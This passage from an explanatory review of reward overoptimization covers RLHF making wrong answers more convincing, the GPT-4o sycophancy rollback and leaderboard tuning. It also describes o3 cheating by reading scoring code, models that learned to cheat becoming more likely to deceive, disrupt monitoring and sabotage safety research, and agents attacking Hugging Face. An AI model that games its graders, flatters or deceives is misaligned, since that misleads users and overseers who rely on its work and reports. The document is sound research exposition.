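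Better data can sometimes correct this length bias, as one would expect of reward-model error. The team removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. With the Stack Exchange data, the correlation with length vanished, and the new policy's answers were much shorter and rated higher than the standard policy's. With the RLCD data, the correlation hardly changed, and with WebGPT, the reward model became barely more accurate than guessing.

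Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat its starting point 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges were language models simulating human annotators, and they may favor length themselves. Their choices depended on more than length, though. The longest of eight answers from the starting policy won only 48% of the time on WebGPT, even though those answers were longer than the ones from the length-trained policy. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so a policy rewarded for length learns to add description instead.

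The people who preferred longer answers may have been right, since longer answers often contain more information. But if they sometimes mistook length for substance, even a reward model that predicted their preferences perfectly would have reproduced that mistake.

### Wrong answers that convinced evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured evaluator error directly. They asked people to judge outputs that two 7-billion-parameter models produced before and after RLHF, on 250 questions for each of two tasks. The evaluators did not know which version they were judging and earned more for correct judgments.

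In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question. They could consult the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens long and would take most people around 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests.

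For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare different chatbots' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

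RLHF hardly changed how often the policies were correct, but it changed the evaluators' verdicts considerably:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' accuracy, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 57.1% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 59.2% → 51.8% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 68.7% → 54.3% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

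The last column covers only questions that both versions of the policy got wrong, so it compares the two versions on the same questions. In the first reading experiment, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. Carelessness does not explain this, because they used the full three minutes for both versions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

In the reading task, both versions of the policy invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more plausible. In one case it made up economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. Its arguments also contradicted themselves less often. In the programming task, its wrong programs were harder to follow and regularly passed every test an evaluator wrote. One passed only 27% of the full test set for its problem, compared with 58% for the earlier version's program, whose mistake was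 easy to find.

The programming experiment separates the two kinds of error well. The two-test reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, and two human evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63, so the reward predicted an evaluator's verdict nearly as well as another evaluator's verdict did. More verdicts of the same kind could have improved the reward only slightly, and the policy would still have learned to write wrong programs that pass simple tests. Giving evaluators more time for each verdict might help, though people can miss serious errors even without a time limit.

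### A dispute about the reading task

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported serious problems in the code for this study. During training, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, which they estimated made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded right. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the original setup, the policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

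They then repeated the experiment for the general reward model, using the full passages and a newer Llama model and letting the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, along with the proxy score. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it no longer fell as the proxy score rose, so the original decline also depended on something else about the older setup.

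According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team said it had left the passages out deliberately, because human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole text either. The critics reply that those judges had other ways to check an argument. The critics examined only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. The programming task has a milder version of the same problem. The software cut off around a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

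The critique seriously weakens the study as evidence about ordinary RLHF, where the reward model can usually see the material an answer refers to. But the human evaluators did have the passage, and they still approved more wrong answers after training. The flawed setup shows what a policy learns when it can't find the right answer and its reward can't detect a wrong one. A task too hard for both the policy and its judges would create similar conditions. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in deployed products trained on user feedback.

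### How an answer can mislead without a plan

Wen and colleagues call the behavior "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended", meaning that the developers did not intend it. They measured what the policies wrote and how people judged it, which cannot establish whether a policy was trying to mislead anyone.

Ordinary training can explain the programming result without any such aim. In a hypothetical example, a policy always solves 35 of 100 problems and never solves the other 65. On those 65, one attempt in five happens to pass the two easiest tests. Training makes whatever passed more likely, until three attempts in five pass. The policy is still correct on 35% of problems, but an evaluator who relies on similar tests now approves 60% of its wrong programs instead of 20%, and total approval rises from 48% to 74%. The policy never has to know that a program is wrong or that a person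 will check it.

The same process could produce false statistics in the reading task. If arguments score higher when they include statistics, training makes statistics more common, and a policy that cannot find real ones will invent plausible substitutes. This takes considerable skill with language, far more than the Atari policies had, but it does not require a model of the reader. The evaluators also played no part in training, so the policy could not have learned from their reactions.

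Two further results bear on intent. When the team trained policies on true correctness instead, the policies became more accurate and their remaining errors misled people far less often, so the flaws in the reward seem to have caused the behavior. The team also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activations. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a certain trigger, but on the policy trained with RLHF, it did little better than chance at picking out wrong programs. The policy may not have represented its wrong programs as wrong, or the detector may not work on a different kind of model.

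## Deployed chatbots trained on user preferences

In the experiments described so far, researchers had some way to check whether a higher score meant a better answer. A company running a chatbot has no gold score to check against. It can see which answers users like and whether those users come back, but these are only proxies for quality. When a chatbot gets worse, people have to infer the cause, mostly from what the company chooses to publish.

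The best-documented case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. For example, when a user jokingly proposed a cafe serving soggy cereal, the chatbot said the idea had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for that investigation.

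### What changed in the GPT-4o update

OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29, 2025, and a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. OpenAI says that besides complimenting users, the model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

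Engineers trained the model with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns. Engineers typically test many small changes to this process separately, then combine the promising ones into a single candidate model.

The April candidate combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI considers this signal useful in general, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

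Changes to a reward that look harmless separately could together train a chatbot to flatter. In an invented example, the original reward scores a candid answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and each of two changes shifts the balance by 0.3 toward flattery. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.2, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1, so training starts to favor it.

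### How the update passed OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed tests of abilities such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although avoiding it was part of OpenAI's published guidelines for model behavior and the company was researching related problems.

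According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and ran A/B tests on the handful that did best on intelligence and safety evaluations. These tests gave the new versions to a small share of users and compared the results with those of the existing model. Users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

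The A/B tests were a weak check on the training because they measured much the same thing that the training rewarded. The metrics OpenAI lists for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. If users like flattery, a model trained on their feedback will produce more of it and then do well in the test. Choosing HH from several candidates also selected for user approval, which amounted to a small best-of-n step on top of the training.

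Only an informal check picked up the problem. Experienced staff talk with each new model before release, and some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that they did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the staff's impressions against positive test results, and it released the update because users in the A/B tests had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

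The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained immediately, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided to reverse the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioral problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to staff impressions, let volunteers try some models before release, and revise how it uses feedback to favor long-term satisfaction.

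The failure therefore got past experienced developers, automated tests and a trial with real users. The damage it did is harder to estimate. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, including three who died. But HH was available for only a few days, so it cannot explain most of these cases, and case reports cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. The average effect of a sycophantic chatbot may be benign. In an experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), talking with one made participants' behavior less polarized on average, though an average can hide serious harm to a few people.

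### How much OpenAI established about the cause

The rollback is good evidence that something in the update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI was much less certain which part was responsible. It called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It thought user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and it had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that teams examined what went into HH and found that they had given too much weight to the conversations users liked.

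The most direct test would be to retrain the update without the thumbs signal and compare the two models. OpenAI describes no such comparison in either account. The new signal also cannot explain all of ChatGPT's sycophancy, because the earlier version OpenAI restored, released in late March and known internally as GG, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the Times counts GG among them.

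Other research makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarizes experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 people. Validating advice made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, yet they preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it. Training on ratings that reflect this mistaken preference would reward assistants for giving validating advice.

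Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, find that under weak optimization pressure, training on user preferences makes a model agree with users' mistakes more often if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than corrections. For example, suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 10% of the time, and each agreeing response scores 0.1 higher than any correction. With a KL penalty weight of 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4, so the model agrees 45% of the time after training. If it had agreed 0.1% of the time before training, the figure would rise to 0.7%.

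A model that is sure of a fact is fairly resistant to sycophancy, but it has no similar protection when judging something like whether a business idea is good. Comparing average rewards can also give false reassurance. Shapira and colleagues show that under strong optimization, a few agreeing responses with extremely high rewards can dominate even if corrections score higher on average.

Public accounts of deployed models seem consistent with reward-model overoptimization, but they don't establish the causes. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI published neither how far training had moved the model from its starting point nor a series of versions trained for different lengths of time, so nobody can plot quality against optimization pressure. The update may have used a worse mixture of rewards without any more optimization than earlier updates. The episode is good evidence that user approval and quality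 diverged in a real product, but weaker evidence that quality first rose and then fell as training continued.

None of these accounts describes GPT-4o's flattery as strategic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* comes closest in its wording, describing sycophantic models as "tailoring responses to exploit quirks in the human evaluators", but it too attributes the episode to how rewards were weighted. GPT-4o was far more capable than the GPT-3 policies of 2022, so limited capability alone does not rule out strategy. The simpler explanation is that GPT-4o learned flattery as a habit because flattering answers earned more reward.

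### A model tuned for a public leaderboard

Human preferences are also used to rank models. Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, does this using its visitors' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. A few weeks earlier, when Meta announced its Llama 4 models in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), it said that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena. That put it just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

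The Maverick model on the leaderboard was an experimental version, not the one Meta had released. After questions from the public, the site's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, they said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) that the model's answers tended to be long, heavily formatted and full of emojis. The released version ranked 32nd when it joined the leaderboard, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

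Some of the experimental version's success came from style. The site's operators had found in *Does style matter?* (2024) that correcting for length and formatting changed the rankings. In *Sentiment Control*, they also corrected for emojis and tone, and the experimental Maverick dropped in rank. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The operators caution that this analysis is observational, so very positive answers may win partly because they are better in other ways.

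*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 models on Chatbot Arena shortly before launching Llama 4. The paper argues that testing many versions and publishing only the best score is a best-of-n search over whole models, which inflates the published score even if every version is equally good. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor with its own models on the leaderboard.

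Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, which corresponds to a standard error of roughly 11. With that much noise, the best of 27 equally good models would typically score about 22 points too high. This is regressional Goodhart, and it doesn't depend on anything the models do. Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they could not measure how much Meta gained this way.

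They also tested whether training on the site's data helps. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different data mixtures and used GPT-4o to judge each against Llama 3.1 8B on prompts collected from the site.

| Share of training data from the site | Win rate on the site's prompts | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

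The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell slightly. The drop did not grow steadily with the amount of site data, and the models learned by imitating answers rather than by optimizing a reward. The experiment shows that a large gain on a preference leaderboard need not carry over to other tasks. It does not show that pursuing such a gain makes a model much worse at them.

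The same caution applies to Llama 4. The gap between the two versions shows how much a ranking can depend on tuning, but not that the experimental version was less accurate. Meta, rather than the model, made the deliberate effort to please voters.

### Sycophancy and verbal habits in later models

Sycophancy has decreased in some later products but has not disappeared. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested both models in ChatGPT's own interface and found that GPT-5 disagreed with users more often but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn. Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily use by 5%. The commercial incentive to favor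 answers that people like evidently remained.

xAI's Grok 4.1 was both more popular and more sycophantic than the model it replaced. xAI used reinforcement learning to improve its style, personality and helpfulness, with other AI models as judges. *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company's launch announcement, reports that users preferred the new model to the previous one 64.78% of the time in blind comparisons. It also debuted in first place on LMArena, where Grok 4 had ranked 33rd.

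xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives results for a test in which users ask a question and suggest a wrong answer. Grok 4 had a sycophancy rate of 7%. The rate for Grok 4.1 was 19% when it reasoned before answering and 23% when it did not, even though xAI had trained it to be less sycophantic. The company does not explain the increase. Training for an appealing personality is an obvious suspect, but xAI changed other things too, and the rewards came from AI judges rather than directly from users.

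Wu and colleagues reviewed evidence up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for newer models. In the clearest case of a developer tracing a habit in a 2026 model to its reward, OpenAI explains in *Where the goblins came from* (2026) why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI noticed that the habit was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per answer as the rest of ChatGPT.

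OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned these creatures with outputs for the same tasks that did not. One reward signal, meant to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it favored the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. The signal applied only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions grew at nearly the same relative rate in outputs without that personality. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own outputs as training examples reinforced the habit.

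This signal rewarded a chosen style and did not come from user votes, so the case provides little evidence about how often preference data causes sycophancy. But OpenAI could identify the responsible signal much more convincingly than in the GPT-4o case, because a word is easy to count and the company could compare answers to the same task. It retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then and mentioned goblins even more often, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the mentions.

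## What greater capability adds

Overoptimization has appeared in policies ranging from small game-playing networks to the model behind ChatGPT, so it does not require high capability. Greater capability could still bring it on sooner, make it harder to notice or make the results worse. This is hard to test because "capability" can mean the size of a network, its skill at a task or its understanding of how people evaluate it. Experiments that vary one of these may show little about the others.

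### Larger policies in simulated environments

The clearest evidence that capability can matter comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained policies of different sizes in simulation to control traffic, manage restrictions during a COVID epidemic, play the Atari game Riverraid and give insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. For each task they defined true rewards and flawed proxies, with nine proxies in total. Some proxies gave one goal too little weight, some replaced a goal with something that only resembles it, and one measured traffic on only part of the road.

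Each policy was trained on a proxy reward and then scored on the true reward. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
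| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Health given too little weight | No | – |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement given too little weight | No | – |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting included | No | – |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, the policy controls cars joining a busy highway. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small policies merge and slow the other cars a little. Policies above a certain size stop their cars on the ramp. Most of the cars are already on the highway, so average speed rises, but the average commute gets much longer because the cars on the ramp stay stuck.

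Pan and colleagues call such a jump a phase transition. A gradual gain in skill could cause one. Suppose an honest strategy earns 10 on both the proxy and the true reward, while an exploit earns 12 on the proxy and 4 on the true reward when it works, and nothing when it fails. If a policy succeeds at the exploit 80% of the time, the exploit's expected proxy reward is 9.6, so training favors the honest strategy. At 85%, the expected proxy reward is 10.2, so training favors the exploit, and the expected true reward drops from 10 to 3.4. Someone who had watched only the weaker policies would have seen no sign of this drop.

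Larger networks sometimes did better on both the proxy and true rewards. In the Riverraid task with a shooting penalty, they flew more skillfully, survived longer and collected more points. Some of the declines depend on whose goals count as the true reward. Larger glucose-control policies reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, so they did worse only for a patient who cares most about cost.

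The team also tested measures of capability other than model size. Giving traffic policies finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. More testing for infections, which gave the COVID policies better information, lowered the true reward slightly.

None of these policies could have had strategic capability. The traffic policies took in the positions and speeds of a few cars and output accelerations. In the merging task with average speed as the proxy, the network that the team trusted as a safe reference had one hidden layer of four units. Ordinary skill at a task was enough to produce both the exploits and the sudden transitions.

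### Why policy size mattered less in the 2022 experiment

The apparent conflict with the result of Gao and colleagues, whose larger policy overoptimized at about the same distance from its starting point as the smaller one, may come from what each experiment held fixed. Gao and colleagues compared policies that had moved equally far, while Pan and colleagues compared policies after training, however far it had moved them. Pan and colleagues count a larger network as having more optimization power, which they define as the range of policies that training can search. A larger policy could therefore overoptimize more after ordinary training and still behave like a smaller one at equal distance.

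One of the Riverraid results suggests that network size and optimization can have different effects. When the proxy reward put too little weight on smooth movement, a larger network did not lower the true reward, but longer training did, after the proxy and true rewards had both initially risen.

The policies also started with different abilities. A policy can overoptimize only if it sometimes produces outputs that its reward overrates. A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters could already write answers that a small reward model overrated, so using a larger policy made little difference. The control policies were trained from scratch, and the smaller ones may never have been able to carry out the exploit. If this explanation is right, size should matter again for language models when the exploit is something a small model cannot write, such as a working program that interferes with its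 own tests.

The kind of reward probably matters as well. A hand-written reward that leaves out political cost has one large gap, which a policy either has the skill to exploit or does not. A learned reward model is more likely to have many small errors, some of which any fluent policy could exploit, so the decline would be gradual. The two experiments differ in all these respects, so they cannot show which difference was decisive.

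### From accidental to deliberate exploits

Current language models can work out how they will be scored, which no traffic policy could do. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a survey post from April 2025 or earlier, argues that this ability has changed reward hacking. Older systems usually found exploits through random exploration, while newer ones often reason about their evaluation and cheat on purpose, sometimes in several steps. In one case, OpenAI's o1-preview had to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model. After several failed attempts, it wrote a version that copied an existing model and added random noise to simulate the training.

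The post suggests two causes, extensive reinforcement learning and greater capability. Reinforcement learning can teach models to persist and, where the grading is faulty, can directly reward cheating. Many of the exploits would also have been too hard for any model from before 2024. Nearly all the post's examples come from models with both properties, so the examples don't show how much each contributed.

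*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, reports that one of these models, OpenAI's o3, cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of tasks for AI agents. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it cheated more than 43 times as often, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run. METR suspects that the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because its tasks let the model read the entire scoring function, and partly because they may be harder. Since the model was the same, opportunity evidently made a large difference.

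METR also checked whether o3 knew what it was doing. After the model had planned an exploit on one task, METR asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks it reliably thought its exploits were what the user wanted. METR then added various instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the results:

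| Added instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

None of the wordings in the table worked well. A difference of 10 points is only two runs, too few to show which wording works best.

A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. METR also reviewed some of the reasoning o3 produced before acting, supplied by OpenAI, and found the same plans there. In these cases o3 modeled its evaluation and chose its output for its effect on the score, so it had strategic capability as defined here.

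However, these exploits targeted scoring programs rather than a learned model of human preference. METR also notes that o3 earned no reward from the evaluations themselves, so it presumably picked up the habit from similar tasks in training. METR expects similar behavior wherever developers use reinforcement learning, including attempts to convince a judge that an answer is good. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues that changed what o3 believed about its grader provides some evidence for this concern. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favored the grader's supposed preferences over human instructions when the two conflicted, and this tendency grew as training progressed.

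### Ability and inclination

Rogero finds that exploits have become more sophisticated, but that the evidence on their frequency is mixed. If capability made models cheat, the most capable ones should cheat most often. A report by the software company Cursor found more cheating in more capable models, except among GPT models. On the benchmark ImpossibleBench, more capable models also cheated more, except among Claude models, but on SpecBench they cheated less. On METR's main set of software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model tested with the same setup.

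The disagreement may arise partly because a model's ability to find an exploit is separate from its inclination to use it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* measured both by fine-tuning open models on 13 types of coding exploit and testing them on 13 others. When a prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 20 billion each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

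Many types of exploit required a minimum level of ability, since a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters missed them altogether. Above that minimum, the model's family mattered more than its size. EleutherAI also tried to produce the behavior with reinforcement learning, but its Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers asked them to look for exploits.

The training tasks may explain some of the differences between models. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a speculative post from 2026, cites a finding that about a third of the official solutions to FrontierMath, a carefully made mathematics benchmark, contained an error. A model trained on problems with wrong official solutions could earn the reward only by getting around the grader. The post also suggests that many training tasks never reward a model for admitting that it is stuck, which would teach it to keep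 trying anything that might work. The problem would begin with a faulty reward, as in the older experiments, and the model's capability would determine how it could respond.

### Wider misbehavior after learned cheating

A model that learns to cheat on programming tests might also misbehave in unrelated situations. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told models about possible exploits, in prompts or additional training documents, and then trained them by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. As Rogero summarizes the results, models that learned to cheat also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. RLHF then removed the misbehavior from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Telling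 the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable worked better.

If this result held generally, flawed rewards would be much more dangerous in models capable enough to connect cheating with other kinds of misconduct. Two groups tested it on open models in 2026, and neither found as strong an effect.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute followed the original procedure with two Olmo 3 models (7 and 32 billion parameters) and two GPT-OSS models (20 and 120 billion). When the prompt described the exploits but told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most training setups. When the information came only from documents, the Olmo models learned to cheat and the GPT-OSS models did not.

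Wider misbehavior was inconsistent and mostly rare. The overall rate was 4% to 6% in the worst runs with prompts and 6% to 13% in the Olmo runs with documents. Most of the increase in the document runs came from a single test about framing a colleague, in which one small model misbehaved 65% of the time. Model size had no consistent effect. The larger Olmo model had a higher overall rate than the smaller one with prompts but a lower rate with documents.

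Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, gave their models no information about exploits. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B discovered them during reinforcement learning on a varied set of coding tasks, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before using one. Training also made both models cheat more on unfamiliar tasks, especially those similar to the training tasks. On the six tests of wider misbehavior from the Anthropic study, their scores stayed near zero, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Adding a strongly worded ban on cheating midway through training did not raise these scores, even though the models soon resumed cheating.

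Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a collection of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. On a new task, the models often tried the first exploit they came up with and then stopped. Both models were capable of broad misalignment, since fine-tuning them on bad examples produced it. One possible explanation for the difference from the original result is that documents about reward hacking teach a model to treat it as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character. Another is that the training was too short or poorly tuned. The original effect may also depend on Claude models or on Anthropic's tasks, which outsiders cannot examine.

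The three studies show that combining a capable model with a faulty reward does not automatically lead to wider misconduct. But all three used programs as graders, so they do not show what happens when a model learns to exploit a reward model trained on human preferences.

When highly capable agents cheat on a test, they can cause harm well beyond it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the attack.

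### When a flawed objective becomes catastrophic

Most known cases of reward hacking have done little damage. METR called o3's cheating "relatively benign" in 2025, because the exploits were easy to spot and the resulting code usually failed in obvious ways. In theory, the same kind of error could be far more serious in a more capable system. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which it would be.

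In their model, a designer first writes or trains a proxy reward. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The reward is "consequentialist" in the sense that it depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. An outcome is a complete history, which for a coding agent would include every future request, log entry and test result.

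The definition of catastrophe uses two reference values. One is the best expected result from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but not very harmful. The other is the result when a highly capable agent maximizes a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. Such an agent might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal, with terrible results for people. The designer sets a safety threshold between these two values, and performance below it counts as catastrophic.

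The safety of random or simple behavior is therefore largely an assumption, which is reasonable wherever causing great harm takes skill. In one of the paper's examples, an agent maintains the software that runs an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would be unlikely to get even one change accepted. A competent agent rewarded for reducing outages might relax the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, which would reduce the number of outages but raise the risk of a major blackout.

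The main theorem says how much information about the designer's wishes the proxy must contain to keep performance above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

V† is the safety threshold, and V̄ and σ̄ are the average and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent pursues an unrelated goal. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two weighted coins whose chances of heads are the two values in parentheses. The quantity p measures how attainable outcomes are. In each possible environment, an agent that fully knows the environment has a maximum chance of bringing about a given outcome. Averaging that maximum over environments gives one value per outcome, and p is the largest of these values.

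In the paper's simplest case, every outcome is either acceptable (worth 1) or unacceptable (worth 0), and the σ̄ term drops out. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is acceptable and the designer wants at least a 50% chance of getting one. Then D is about 4 bits. If each outcome is attainable in one environment in 1,000, the proxy must contain at least 4,000 bits of information about the true reward. If each is attainable in one environment in a billion, the proxy must contain about 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes.

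The requirement grows because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be possible. The agent will choose the highest-ranked outcome it can reach, so the proxy must rank an acceptable outcome at the top of every likely set of options. With an attainability of one in a billion, the designer needs a list of about a billion acceptable outcomes. A designer can correct any particular failure after noticing it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to rule them all out beforehand.

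Aouad and colleagues also found that limited information restricts what optimization can achieve, but in their model a policy with too little information stops improving. Here such a policy does harm, because an arbitrary outcome is assumed to be much worse than leaving things as they are.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that rewards are independent. In the main theorem, learning that one outcome is acceptable gives no information about any other, however similar. Real reward models are useful because they generalize from their training examples. A second theorem allows limited generalization by dividing outcomes into groups, with the same reward for everything in a group and independent rewards between groups. The same formula then applies to groups, and p becomes the attainability of the most attainable group.

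Marklund and colleagues expect this to help little, because similar outcomes will often be attainable in the same environments. If so, a group of similar outcomes is hardly easier to reach than any one of them. But the bound would be much smaller if designers could describe a broad class of acceptable outcomes that an agent could reach in almost any environment. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work.

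It also proves a more encouraging result, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. Suppose the agent maximizes

λ × average proxy score − KL

where the KL divergence measures its distance from the uninformed policies. This is the penalized objective of RLHF in another form, with λ equal to 1/τ. However little information the designer can provide, some proxy and some positive λ give better results than any uninformed policy, as long as some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. Limited optimization can thus be useful even when unlimited optimization of the same proxy would be catastrophic. The theorem does not say how large the benefit is or how a designer would find the right λ.

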